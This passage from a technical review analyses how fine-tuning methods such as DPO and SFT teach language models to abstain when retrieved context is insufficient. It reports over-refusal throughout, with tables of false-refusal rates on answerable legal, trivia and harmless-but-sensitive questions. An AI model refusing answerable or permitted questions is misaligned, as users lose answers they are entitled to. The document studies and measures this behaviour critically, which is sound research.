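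Maniyar and colleagues conclude that the model can't reliably abstain without the instruction. That is fair if only the template counts as abstaining, or if 21% invented answers is too many for legal work. But judged by the meaning of its answers, the model abstained in most of the cases where it should have. If it also refused 5% of the questions with the right passage (the paper gives no figure), its separation would be 2.45, more than twice as high as with the instruction. The small model may have been fairly good at recognizing a random passage until the prompt included a stock refusal.

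A test that counts only exact copies of the template would miss all of this. It can also report an improvement where none occurred. The table shows a hypothetical model that makes the same decisions before and after training but learns to use the template for every refusal:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient context: refuses in any words | 80% | 80% |
| Insufficient context: uses the template | 10% | 80% |
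| Sufficient context: refuses in any words | 20% | 20% |
| Sufficient context: uses the template | 2% | 20% |
| Separation, any words | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| Separation, template only | 0.77 | 1.68 |

The counting error can also distort separation, which is calculated from the affected rates. Maniyar and colleagues don't specify whether they counted only the template as a refusal in their main test. If they did, some of the improvement they measured after DPO could be a change in wording.

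Searching for the template anywhere in a response creates the opposite error, because a model may refuse and then answer anyway. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* avoids both errors by having a language model judge what each response does. The judge is told to count a response as an attempt to answer if it gives a substantive answer, even if it also calls the context insufficient, or if it gives a yes/no answer with any number of caveats.

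### Short refusals and long answers

Refusals are also much shorter than answers, at least in some datasets. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* reports the average number of tokens in its preference pairs:

| Context | Preferred response | Rejected response | Pairs | Preferred length | Rejected length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Answer | Refusal | 610 | 93.9 | 10.6 |
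| Insufficient | Refusal | Answer | 347 | 11.9 | 104.3 |
| Sufficient | Better answer | Worse answer | 263 | 76.6 | 78.4 |

If every token had a log-probability of −0.5, the average refusal in the second row would total about −6 and the average answer about −52. Ranking responses by total log-probability would therefore favor the refusal, whatever the context contains. DPO's margin starts at zero, but length still affects how it grows. Lowering the log-probability of each answer token by about 0.1 would widen the gap between these two responses by about 10, while making every refusal token certain would widen it by only about 6. Training can therefore change the margin substantially by making the model slightly less likely to write long text.

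A model can't fit both kinds of pair by length alone, since the longer response is preferred in the first row and rejected in the second. But it could learn to rely on a superficial cue in the context, writing something short or beginning with the template whenever the passages look off topic. Either habit would produce a low loss without the model checking whether the passages support a claim.

The copper horse armor question shows how this could fail. A preference for short responses wouldn't rule out "8 armor points", which is short but unsupported. It would count against a long refusal that lists the kinds of armor in the passages and notes that copper is missing, even though that would be a good response.

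Some evidence suggests that models have such a preference. The paper that introduced the legal dataset also tested models on ContextualJudgeBench, a general set of response pairs with context, by checking which response had the higher total log-probability. In the question-answering pairs, Ministral-8B favored the better response 82% of the time when that response was more concise, but only 28% of the time when it was more complete. DPO training raised the second figure to 50%, no better than guessing. In a review of 40 of the trained model's remaining errors, 55% were cases where it still favored a shorter, less complete response.

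Length-normalized losses remove the penalty for each extra token, but a memorized template still tends to score higher per token than a freely worded answer.

Another remedy is to match the lengths of the two responses. The legal researchers had Ministral-8B rewrite the one-line refusals in their preferred responses as two or three sentences that explain why the context is insufficient. They then trained models on the original or the rewritten legal pairs and measured how often the preferred response had the higher average log-probability per token:

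| Training | Gemma 2-2B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 59.3% |
| Original legal pairs | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| Length-balanced legal pairs | 81.1% | 81.8% |

The improvement of about 20 points is far larger than sampling error on 280 test pairs, and the researchers attribute it to better-balanced lengths. But they also changed the content of the pairs where the context was sufficient, replacing the short rejected refusal with an invented answer. Refusals then remained only in the pairs where they were the preferred response. A model could get all of those pairs right by always favoring the refusal, and no pair would penalize it for refusing needlessly.

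The researchers rewrote the test pairs the same way, so the test can't detect this shortcut either. They also measured only which of two given responses a model favors, not what it writes itself. The result supports their claim that such scores depend on how the pairs are built, but it doesn't show that matching lengths teaches a model to recognize insufficient context. A cleaner experiment would use the same long refusal as the preferred response when the context is insufficient and as the rejected response when it is sufficient.

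### Varied wording in safety refusals

The most direct test of refusal wording concerns safety refusals and uses SFT rather than preference pairs. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, divided refusals of harmful requests into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals, changing only the form of the refusals. Then they tested the models on harmless questions that sound harmful, such as where to shoot a good photo. The false-refusal rates were:

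| Refusals in the training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock statement, then explanation | 60% | 48% | 52% | 53% |
| One of 15 varied statements, then explanation | 45% | 37% | 52% | 45% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 55% | 48% | 45% | 35% |
| Explanation only | 35% | 24% | 32% | 29% |

Varying the statement reduced false refusals for three of the models and made no difference for Gemma. But it also raised Mistral's compliance with harmful requests, from 1% to 10% on one test and from 0% to 9% on another. On the first test, separation fell from about 2.4 to 1.6, so the varied wording made Mistral refuse less without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Training on explanations alone worked better for all four models, and their compliance with harmful requests stayed at 6% or below.

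Even a friendly phrase without a refusal led to more false refusals than the explanation alone. Kim and Kim take this as evidence that a repeated opening encourages the model to react to superficial features of the request. They also measured the entropy of the first token, which is near zero when the model is almost certain how to begin and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. For harmful requests, it was 0.04 in the Llama model trained with stock statements and 1.11 in the one trained on explanations alone, which is about what three equally likely first tokens would give.

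Kim and Kim also tried to show that models come to associate the stock statement with particular words. They added it only to the training refusals for requests that contained one chosen word. When that word was "steal", Llama's compliance with harmless questions about stealing fell from 64% to 52%, and Mistral's fell from 68% to 40%. There were only 50 questions per word, so Llama's drop was six questions. The effect was also not always specific to the chosen word. Llama's compliance with questions about money fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word, but also to 42% when any of the other four was.

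The advantage of explanations here seems to come more from their content than their length. Kim and Kim cut each explanation to its first sentence, which averaged 98 characters, compared with 89 for the stock statement alone. Models trained on these single sentences had false-refusal rates of 26–34%, while those trained on the statement alone had rates of 45–58%.

Some of this probably also applies when information is missing. Abstention data often repeats one exact sentence thousands of times, so it is even more uniform than the stock statements in this experiment. A model could associate that sentence with off-topic vocabulary, much as Llama and Mistral seem to have associated their stock statements with "steal". But Kim and Kim's data had no pairs in which a needless refusal was the rejected response. Mirrored data includes such pairs, which should weaken the effect. The mixed results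 for 15 phrasings suggest that varying the wording may not be enough to reduce over-refusal.

### When a non-answer counts as a refusal

A study of safety refusals in Hausa, a major West African language, shows another way in which tests can misjudge refusals. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on translated data. One version used 3,000 examples that people had corrected, and the other added 7,000 uncorrected machine translations. Each version had an SFT stage followed by DPO. Google's Gemini judged the responses to 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts:

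| Training | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Quality of responses to harmful requests (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 9.6% | 0.021 |
| SFT, corrected data | 100% | 40.5% | 0.238 |
| SFT, all data | 100% | 24.5% | 0.350 |
| SFT then DPO, corrected data | 100% | 11.0% | 0.023 |
| SFT then DPO, all data | 100% | 11.0% | 0.036 |

DPO cut false refusals to 11.0%, but Gemini rated 94–95% of the responses to harmful requests as low quality. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that a model learns how to refuse from SFT and when to refuse from DPO. They say the wording is poor because DPO rewards the model only for preferring one response over another, not for writing fluently.

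The published examples suggest that DPO may have undone much of what SFT taught instead of refining it. Asked how to steal candles from a shop, both DPO models produced garbled text about the shop and didn't refuse. The untrained model did much the same. Nonsense counted as a refusal because Gemini could label a response to a harmful request only as safe or unsafe, and nonsense is safe. The DPO models were also close to the untrained one in false refusals, in quality and in how often they helped with harmless requests.

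For missing information, the equivalent mistake would be to count every response without an unsupported answer as an abstention. A rambling or empty response would pass, even though the user wouldn't learn from it that the documents lack the answer. A good test must check that the response includes this information and score its readability separately.

Judging by meaning also depends on the judge's instructions. Kim and Kim compared two sets of instructions on responses to harmless questions. With the looser set, which counted vague or evasive replies as compliance, the judge agreed only moderately with human raters (a Cohen's kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). With the stricter set, which counted a reply as compliance only if it provided what the user had asked for, kappa was 0.81.

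A fixed sentence still has a practical advantage, because software can detect it without a judge, and it can come at the end of the refusal. In Kim and Kim's experiment, moving it there from the beginning lowered the false-refusal rate for all four models, including drops from 60% to 44% for Llama and from 53% to 37% for Qwen. If the same holds for insufficient context, a developer could train the model to explain what the documents lack and then end with the fixed sentence.

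## How the share of refusal pairs sets the tendency to refuse

After preparing the contexts and responses, a developer must decide what share of the pairs should prefer a refusal. That share affects how often the model refuses, even if the model learns nothing about which contexts are sufficient.

### A model that ignores the context

Suppose a model can't tell sufficient contexts from insufficient ones. All it can do is raise or lower the refusal's log-probability relative to the answer's by the same amount everywhere. Let p be the share of pairs that prefer the refusal, and let m be the margin in the refusal's favor, β × (change for the refusal − change for the answer). A refusal pair has a loss of −ln σ(m). An answer pair has the opposite preference, so its loss is −ln σ(−m). The mean loss is

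L(m) = −p ln σ(m) − (1 − p) ln σ(−m)

The slope of this curve is σ(m) − p. The loss therefore falls as long as σ(m) is below p and rises once σ(m) is above it, so the minimum is where σ(m) = p, or

m = ln( p / (1 − p) )

At that point the mean loss is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the binary entropy of p, which measures how unpredictable the labels are.

| Share of refusal pairs (p) | Best margin | Mean loss | Shift in log-odds toward refusing, β = 0.1 |
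|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.847 | 0.611 | −8.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.847 | 0.611 | 8.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.197 | 0.325 | 22.0 |

A shift of 8.5 multiplies the odds of the refusal against the answer by almost 4,800. In the earlier example, where the refusal started with a lead of 2 in both contexts, 70% refusal pairs would raise that lead to 10.5. An even mix would leave it at 2, and about 45% refusal pairs would remove it.

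The loss can fall below the entropy of the mix only if the model distinguishes sufficient from insufficient contexts, so the entropy is a better baseline than 0.693 when the mix is uneven. With 90% refusal pairs, a model that has learned nothing about contexts reaches a loss of 0.325, which is lower than the 0.371 of the model that used the context in the worked example.

The calculation assumes that the DPO loss is the only loss, that the same shift applies to every pair, and that training continues until the loss reaches its minimum. Adding an SFT term would pull the model toward a different point. A context-blind model minimizes that term by refusing with a probability equal to the share of refusals among the chosen responses, however often it refused before training.

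Pairs that compare a right answer with a wrong one don't count toward p, because making refusals more likely doesn't change their loss. In the legal dataset described earlier, 347 of the 1,220 pairs (28%) prefer a refusal. But 263 of the pairs compare two answers, so p is 347 out of 957, or 36%.

If the refusal is the preferred response in every counted pair, p is 1 and the loss has no minimum. The model then refuses more and more as long as training continues, and its final refusal rate depends on where it started and how fast it learned. This may partly explain why Suresh and colleagues got refusal rates from 31% to 89% after training three models with DPO, if their data, like that of *MoHoBench*, had no pairs in which an answer was preferred to a refusal.

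The number of refusal examples also matters when training stops early. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes adding about 2,000 refusal messages to about 60,000 DPO pairs from a general chat dataset. The resulting model refused only 21.6% of time-related test questions, and the same messages worked better in SFT. As the researchers added more refusals, they needed contrast data (similar questions that the model should answer) to limit false refusals.

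### When the model can partly tell contexts apart

Most models pick up some evidence about whether a context suffices. Call that evidence s. The same calculation then applies separately to each value of s, and by Bayes' rule the best margin is the sum of two terms:

m(s) = ln( p / (1 − p) ) + ln( P(s | insufficient) / P(s | sufficient) )

The first term depends on the share of refusal pairs and is the same for every question, while the second depends on the context. The next table applies this formula to the bell curves from signal-detection theory, for a model that starts without a tilt and refuses whenever m(s) is above zero. Each cell gives the correct-refusal rate, then the false-refusal rate.

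| Separation | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | 41% / 9% | 71% / 29% | 91% / 59% |
| 1.68 | 63% / 9% | 80% / 20% | 91% / 37% |
| 3.00 | 89% / 4% | 93% / 7% | 96% / 11% |

Separation is constant along each row, so changing the share of refusal pairs only moves the threshold for refusing. The share matters most for models that are poor at telling sufficient context from insufficient context. Raising it from 50% to 70% increases the weakest model's false-refusal rate from 29% to 59%, but increases the strongest model's by only about 4 percentage points.

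The same effect occurs in other kinds of models, such as decision trees. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) discusses how a larger share of one class in the training data moves a tree's boundary so that more cases fall into that class. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) describes a standard correction, which subtracts the logarithm of each class's share in training from its score and adds the logarithm of its share in actual use. The paper warns that counting training examples can give the wrong correction, since a model may not have fully learned their proportions, and recommends estimating the tendency from the model's own predictions. That advice suits abstention training, which often stops well before the loss reaches its minimum.

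### The refusal ratio in Divide-Then-Align

Sun and colleagues varied the "IDK ratio", the proportion of training examples whose preferred response is "I don't know". They raised it from 0.1 and used 0.7 in their other tuning experiments. That is about twice the share of their test questions (34%) whose answer was in neither the passages nor Llama-2-7B's memory. The formula's p is higher still, because it excludes pairs that compare two answers, as many of DTA's other pairs do. If half of the remaining 30% compared two answers, p would be 0.7/0.85, or about 0.82.

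As the share of refusal pairs rose to 0.7, abstention F1 and answer F1 both improved. Answer F1 improved because precision (the share of attempted answers that were right) rose by more than recall (the share of answerable questions answered correctly) fell. Beyond 0.7, the model refused too much and abstention F1 dropped. Over the whole range, the model gave steadily fewer correct answers both to questions it could answer only from memory and to questions it could answer only from the passages.

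Sun and colleagues conclude that moderate ratios strike the best balance, which is fair for their test. But abstention F1 could rise and fall in the same way even if the model's ability to separate answerable from unanswerable questions never changed. Suppose a model has a fixed separation of 1.19, the value for the full DTA method, and 34% of the test questions are unanswerable. Its abstention F1 is 43 when it refuses 30% of the unanswerable questions, 64 when it refuses 75%, and 58 when it refuses 95%. If it refuses every question in the test, it scores 51.

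They attribute the fall in correct answers to having fewer examples from the two groups concerned at higher ratios. With 5,000 pairs, a ratio of 0.1 leaves 4,500 for teaching the model to answer, and a ratio of 0.7 leaves 1,500. The threshold and the number of answer pairs therefore changed together. Adding refusal pairs to a fixed set of answer pairs would have separated the two effects somewhat better.

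The ratio stayed at 0.7 in the experiment on data size. Cutting the data to 20% made overall accuracy, answers and abstention much worse, but 10,000 pairs also did worse than 5,000. (The main text of the paper describes a training set of 10,000.) Sun and colleagues suggest that the additional data may be noisy, but if the extra pairs come from the same pipeline, the proportion of bad labels should stay about the same. Doubling the data also doubles the number of training steps over three passes, which could take the model closer to the lopsided minimum and make it refuse more. These were single runs, so some of the difference may also be chance.

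### What a wrong answer costs

The right tendency to refuse depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points and a refusal earns 0. If the model's answer has a probability q of being right, its expected score is q − k(1 − q). This is above zero when

q > k / (1 + k)

With k = 1, the model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. An answer with a 60% chance of being right is then worth 0.2 points on average. With k = 3, the threshold is 75%, and the same answer loses 0.6 points. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the rule the other way round: to make t the right confidence threshold, charge t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. (They print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.)

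Most benchmarks give no points for a refusal and subtract none for a mistake. This makes k zero, so guessing always scores at least as well as refusing. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the instructions for each question. They argue that without a stated threshold, no single model will be best in general unless it is always correct. They concede that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, which differs between applications and users.

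The rule depends on the chance that the answer is right, not the chance that the context suffices. The best model Joren and colleagues tested was right in 62% of cases with insufficient context. With k = 1, it would therefore gain by answering all of those questions, unless the developer counts every unsupported answer as an error.

The penalty can also guide the mix of pairs. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026), which is about classifiers in general, sets the decision threshold by multiplying the ratio of the two kinds of error cost by the ratio of the two classes' frequencies. For abstention, suppose that the model is always right when it answers an answerable question and always wrong when it answers an unanswerable one. If a share u of the questions in actual use is unanswerable, the mix that builds in the right threshold is

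p / (1 − p) = k × u / (1 − u)

| Penalty k | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds | p if 10% of questions are unanswerable | p if 34% are unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 34% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 61% |
| 9 | 90% | 50% | 82% |

With an even mix, in an application where 10% of questions are unanswerable, a wrong answer therefore counts as nine times as bad as the loss of a right one. With DTA's questions, the same formula gives a penalty of about 4.5 for 70% refusal pairs and about 9 for a p of 0.82. Sun and colleagues' measure of overall accuracy gives equal credit to a correct answer and a correct refusal, so it counts a wrong answer and a needless refusal as equally bad.

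Mirrored pairs fix the share of refusal pairs, p, at 0.5. Dropping some of them to change p would make the label partly predictable from the question's wording. A developer can instead keep all the mirrored pairs and give refusal pairs more or less weight in the loss.

### A contest with a penalty for wrong answers

The 2025 KDD Cup, a contest that Meta organized, used k = 1. Its questions were about images, mostly from smart glasses. Systems could search an image database in all three tasks and web pages in two of them. *CRAG-MM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the questions and scoring. According to Meta, more than 900 people took part.

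*DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25*, from Peking University and Huawei, describes three kinds of refusal training. The team counted a question as unanswerable if its own system had trouble answering it correctly. In SFT, the target was the reference answer for answerable questions and "I don't know" for the others. DPO used answer pairs and refusal pairs, and the rejected response in each refusal pair was an invented answer. The third kind was reinforcement learning with the contest's scoring as the reward.

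Labels based on whether the system succeeds fit the cost rule well. Suppose a group of questions look alike to the model, and it answers them correctly with probability q. If the pairs keep their natural proportions, the refusal is the preferred response in a share 1 − q of them. The best margin is then ln((1 − q)/q), which favors refusing exactly when q is below 50%, the right threshold for k = 1. For k = 3, a developer could count each refusal pair three times. The DB3 paper doesn't give its proportions, so it isn't clear how close the team came to matching the cost rule.

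The labels also depend on the judge. The team chose a prompt for GPT-4o-mini that imitated the contest's automatic judge, even though it rejected many answers that people would accept. A strict judge lowers the measured q, so more questions count as unanswerable.

DB3 found the refusal training "tricky and highly unstable" and kept many versions of the model from different runs. One way of combining them applied the cost rule to whole subjects, using the best version for each subject area and refusing every question in areas where no version had a positive score. Elaborate combinations greatly improved results on the team's own validation data but were heavily overfitted, so the final system used a simpler one.

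In Meta's published final scores, DB3 came second in the first two tasks, with 8.4% and 22.1%, and first in the third, with 36.8%. It also won the grand prize for images taken from the wearer's point of view. A score of 8.4% means the points for right answers exceeded the penalties for wrong ones by 8.4 per 100 questions. A system that refused everything would have scored 0. The DB3 paper reports no results without the refusal training, so we can't tell from the placings how much that training contributed.

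The same team had won all three tasks in the 2024 contest, also with k = 1. Xia, Chen and Gao (2024), in *Winning Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 24*, first tried telling the model to say "i don't know" when unsure, but it then refused questions it had answered correctly before. They switched to SFT, giving a question the refusal label only if the system had answered it wrongly and the context didn't contain the answer. If the context did contain the answer, they used the reference answer as the target, hoping the model would learn to find it.

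*A Curriculum Learning Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, by a rival team (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2025), gives clearer evidence about the mix, though from reinforcement learning. After SFT, the team's model was right in only 34% of its attempts. With k = 1, a model that is right this rarely and can't tell its good attempts from its bad ones does best by never answering. Ordinary reinforcement learning brought the model's refusal rate to 90.9%.

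Zhang and colleagues then trained a model in stages, starting with only questions that GPT-4.1 could answer, after which the model refused 5.6% of test questions. It refused 36.0% after a second stage with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and 58.7% after a third with twice as many hard ones. Each stage added to the total training, so longer training may explain part of the increase. But more changed than the model's threshold for refusing. Between the first and third stages, wrong answers fell from 59.5% to 13.1% of all questions, while right answers fell only from 34.9% to 28.2%. If the model had refused the same number of additional questions at random, it would have lost over half of its right answers.

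Wang and colleagues compare an unnamed winning team's system with its base model and with GPT-5 on single questions. The last column recalculates the scores for a penalty of 3:

| System | Correct | Refused | Wrong | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B with retrieval | 35.3% | 20.8% | 43.9% | −8.6% | −96.4% |
| Winning team | 29.3% | 61.2% | 9.6% | 19.7% | 0.5% |
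| GPT-5 with web search | 62.7% | 6.8% | 30.5% | 32.2% | −28.8% |

The winning team's results come from a different set of test questions, and GPT-5 had access to a richer source of web pages, so the comparison is rough. GPT-5 scores higher under the contest's rule because it answers far more questions correctly. Once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 1.6 points, the system that refuses most questions scores higher.

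## Effects on over-refusal in the developers' own tests

Some developers report that preference training reduced over-refusal, while others report that it taught a model to refuse. The difference depends largely on how the model behaved before training. Training can reduce needless refusals in a model that already refuses too much, but a model that answers everything has none to remove, so the number can only stay at zero or rise.

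### Models that began by refusing too much

Cheng and colleagues had an early success with Llama-2-7b-chat, which had to answer without any documents and almost never responded on its own that it didn't know. By the same ten-out-of-ten rule that DTA uses, 45% of 11,313 TriviaQA test questions counted as known, as did 25% of 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches used only for testing.

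The developers tried prompting the model to admit ignorance, then SFT, then DPO. For DPO, they first ran SFT on half of the data, then sampled responses from the resulting model to build preference pairs from the other half. In the table, right answers and the total in the last column are shares of all questions.

| Test | Method | Right answers | Correct-refusal rate | Right answers plus correct refusals |
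|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Prompt | 37.4% | 53.8% | 66.9% |
| TriviaQA | SFT | 28.6% | 84.1% | 74.8% |
| TriviaQA | DPO | 39.3% | 70.2% | 77.9% |
| Natural Questions | Prompt | 19.8% | 55.4% | 61.5% |
| Natural Questions | SFT | 15.9% | 71.7% | 69.9% |
| Natural Questions | DPO | 20.9% | 60.5% | 66.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made the model refuse 43% of the TriviaQA questions whose answers it knew. Direct preference optimization (DPO) restored the lost answers. It also produced more right answers and more correct refusals than the prompting baseline, and changing the refusal threshold alone could not have improved both.

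DPO's advantage over SFT is less clear, because DPO gained answers but lost correct refusals. The published totals allow a rough estimate of its false-refusal rate. If both models were right whenever they attempted a known question, and equally accurate on the unknown questions they attempted, DPO's false-refusal rate would be about 24% and its separation about 1.2, practically the same as SFT's 1.18. The models got some unknown questions right because the rule for counting a question as known is so strict. Other plausible assumptions give DPO a separation between 1.0 and 1.5.

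The results on Natural Questions fit a shift in the threshold. DPO again refused less often than SFT, but this time its total was lower. Three quarters of these questions were unknown to the model, so answering more readily lost more than it gained. Cheng and colleagues give much the same explanation.

The developers also asked 8,857 unanswerable questions about made-up entities. The prompted model already refused 91.7% of them, and the SFT and DPO models both refused 98%. This test doesn't show the difference between the two methods because the questions are too easy to recognize as unanswerable.

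The largest improvement in any of these studies comes from the Australian court judgments. Maniyar and colleagues repeated their test with right and random passages after training Llama 3.2 1B with DPO:

| | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-refusal rate | 87.3% | 99.3% |
| False-refusal rate | 53.2% | 1.5% |
| Separation | 1.06 | 4.63 |
| BERTScore with the right passage | 0.853 | 0.907 |

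(Neither 53.2% nor 1.5% corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 150, so the false-refusal rates may rest on a slightly different count.)

Because these rates are so extreme, one more wrong decision on the random passages would lower separation by about 0.24. But even pessimistic estimates of both rates leave it above 3, so the improvement is real on this test. In one example, the untrained model refused a question about *R v Gutierrez* although the passage contained a detailed timeline of the appellant's actions. After DPO, it listed those actions in order. In another, the untrained model tried to answer a question about *Douar v R* from unrelated treaty provisions, and after DPO it refused.

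The untrained model is a weak baseline, though. Without the instruction to refuse, its separation may already have been around 2.45.

A more serious limitation is that the wrong passages were chosen at random in both training and testing, so a model could do well just by noticing that a passage is about a different case.

BERTScore measures how closely a response resembles the reference answer in meaning. The untrained model had refused over half of these questions, and a refusal doesn't resemble the reference answer, so fewer refusals can raise the score even if the answers don't improve. If answers score about 0.11 higher than refusals on average, the drop in refusals explains the whole increase.

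Maniyar and colleagues also ran a test closer to real use, in which the model received the top four passages from a search. DPO and an improved search method together raised BERTScore from 0.848 to 0.866. Even with the improved search, about a quarter of the top four passages came from the wrong document, so this test probably included harder cases than random passages. But the researchers didn't report refusal rates for it or test DPO separately from the improved search.

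### Models that began by answering everything

Besides RAAT, Sun and colleagues applied DTA to two other models fine-tuned to cope with unhelpful passages: Ret-Robust, which never refused, and ChatQA, which rarely did. The table shows the results on the 3,000 test questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. The false-refusal rates and separations are again calculated from precision and recall. The last two columns give the share of right answers in the "memory only" and "passages only" groups.

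| Model | Correct-refusal rate | False-refusal rate | Separation | Answerable questions answered correctly | Attempted answers that were right | Right, memory only | Right, passages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAAT (Llama-2-7b) | 0% | 0% | – | 70.2% | 46.2% | 76.3% | 61.7% |
| RAAT with DTA | 65.0% | 21% | 1.19 | 63.7% | 65.5% | 68.9% | 52.8% |
| Ret-Robust (Llama-2-13b) | 0% | 0% | – | 71.0% | 51.6% | 90.0% | 44.5% |
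| Ret-Robust with DTA | 56.7% | 12% | 1.33 | 67.9% | 65.3% | 76.8% | 45.5% |
| ChatQA (Llama-3-8b) | 10.2% | 1.7% | 0.86 | 60.9% | 45.0% | 54.5% | 46.8% |
| ChatQA with DTA | 67.9% | 17% | 1.41 | 64.5% | 67.2% | 62.8% | 48.9% |

All three models learned to refuse, and they also began to refuse questions they should have answered. But about two thirds of the answers they attempted were right, up from about half.

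Sun and colleagues say that DTA falls short at ignoring unhelpful passages and using good ones, and they attribute this to the trade-off with abstention. Both abilities got worse for RAAT. Ret-Robust lost 13 points on the memory-only questions but used good passages about as well as before. ChatQA improved on both. It had room to improve on the memory-only questions, since the original Llama-3-8b got 76.0% of them right, compared with ChatQA's 54.5%.

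The false-refusal rate also overstates what users lost. Before DTA, RAAT answered 70 of every 100 answerable questions correctly and 30 incorrectly. Afterward, it answered 64 correctly and 15 incorrectly, and refused 21. Refusing 21 at random would have lost about 15 correct answers instead of 6 or 7, so many of the needless refusals seem to have replaced wrong answers. These refusals still count as errors in the test because the information was available, but a user is usually better off with a refusal than a wrong answer.

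ChatQA is the most useful of the three models for judging whether DTA helps a model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, because it already refused some questions before DTA. Its separation between the two rose from 0.86 to 1.41, well beyond sampling error. If DTA had only moved the threshold for refusing, the separation would have stayed near 0.86, and at the same 67.9% rate of correct refusals the model would have refused about 35% of the answerable questions instead of 17%.

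### Nine models with the same training data

The legal study and DTA differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to show that the starting point matters. Trust-Align allows a better comparison because Song and colleagues trained nine models on the same data and tested each on ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5.

The developers emphasize the comparison with FRONT, a fine-tuning method that aims to improve citations. Their refusal score averages two F1 scores, one for refusing and one for answering. With Llama-3-8b, Trust-Align scored higher than FRONT by 24 points on ASQA, 48 on QAMPARI and 46 on ELI5. But the FRONT model answered at least 99% of the questions in every test, and most questions in QAMPARI and ELI5 are unanswerable. On ELI5, a model that refuses every question scores 44.2, compared with 17.2 for one that answers every question.

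The untrained models are a more informative baseline. With the refusal instruction and two examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8b refused nearly everything, while Qwen-2.5-7b mostly kept answering. Each cell gives the value before and after Trust-Align. (The ASQA rates follow from the published refusal scores and shares of answered questions.)

| Model and test | Questions answered | Correct-refusal rate | False-refusal rate | Separation | Refusal score |
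|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8b, ASQA | 1.5% → 56.4% | 99.7% → 64.8% | 97.9% → 31.8% | 0.72 → 0.85 | 28.6 → 65.5 |
| Llama-3-8b, QAMPARI | 3.9% → 22.4% | 97.9% → 89.1% | 91.9% → 50.2% | 0.63 → 1.23 | 48.6 → 70.7 |
| Llama-3-8b, ELI5 | 0% → 15.5% | 100% → 89.7% | 100% → 64.7% | – → 0.88 | 44.2 → 63.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7b, ASQA | 92.1% → 59.5% | 17.5% → 62.1% | 2.6% → 28.5% | 1.00 → 0.88 | 54.3 → 66.2 |
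| Qwen-2.5-7b, QAMPARI | 56.3% → 32.1% | 55.7% → 80.4% | 14.9% → 38.0% | 1.18 → 1.16 | 63.7 → 70.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7b, ELI5 | 82.7% → 21.0% | 21.3% → 84.7% | 1.9% → 57.0% | 1.27 → 0.85 | 37.1 → 63.8 |

The same data reduced Llama's false refusals but increased Qwen's. Both models' refusal scores rose on all three tests, although Qwen's separation didn't improve on any of them. Its 1.27 on ELI5 is based on only four needless refusals, so the apparent drop there may be due to chance. Trust-Align mostly changed Qwen's threshold for refusing, and this raised its refusal scores because Qwen had been refusing too little for these tests.

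GPT-4's results support the same point about the score. With only the instruction and examples, GPT-4 refused 37.3% of the unanswerable QAMPARI questions and 1.0% of the answerable ones. Its refusal score was 55.5, against 70.7 for the trained Llama-3-8b, but its separation was about 2.0, against Llama's 1.23. GPT-4's separation figure is imprecise because it rests on three needless refusals, but it is probably at least 1.5. GPT-4 was better at telling the two kinds of question apart and scored lower because it was more inclined to answer.

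The share of questions a model answers can also be misleading. Song and colleagues expect it to match the share of answerable questions in the test. After training, Qwen answered 21.0% of the ELI5 questions, close to the 20.7% that were answerable. However, only 89 of the 210 questions it answered were answerable, and it refused the other 118 answerable ones.

The effect on usefulness also depended on how the models performed before training. Song and colleagues measured the share of document-supported claims that each answer covered, counting a refusal of an answerable question as zero. On QAMPARI, average coverage rose from 3% to 31% for Llama and fell from 42% to 31% for Qwen. On ELI5, Qwen's coverage fell from 71% to 24%. Most of that drop came from needless refusals, but coverage also fell on the answerable questions Qwen did answer, from about 72% to 57%. Qwen's citations improved on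 all three tests, most of all on QAMPARI, where its citation score rose from 39.3 to 53.5.

All nine models on three tests make 27 cases in which to check the pattern:

| False-refusal rate before training | Cases | Average before | Average after | Cases where it fell | Cases where it rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 14 | 83% | 39% | 14 | 0 |
| Below 50% | 13 | 13% | 47% | 1 | 12 |

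The one exception is Phi-3.5-mini on ASQA, where the rate fell from 35% to 23%.

Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a refusal rate near 100% has little room to rise and one near 0% has little room to fall. But models with rates in the middle followed it too. After training, Qwen-2.5-3b's refusal rate fell from 60% to 16% on QAMPARI and rose from 12% to 66% on ELI5.

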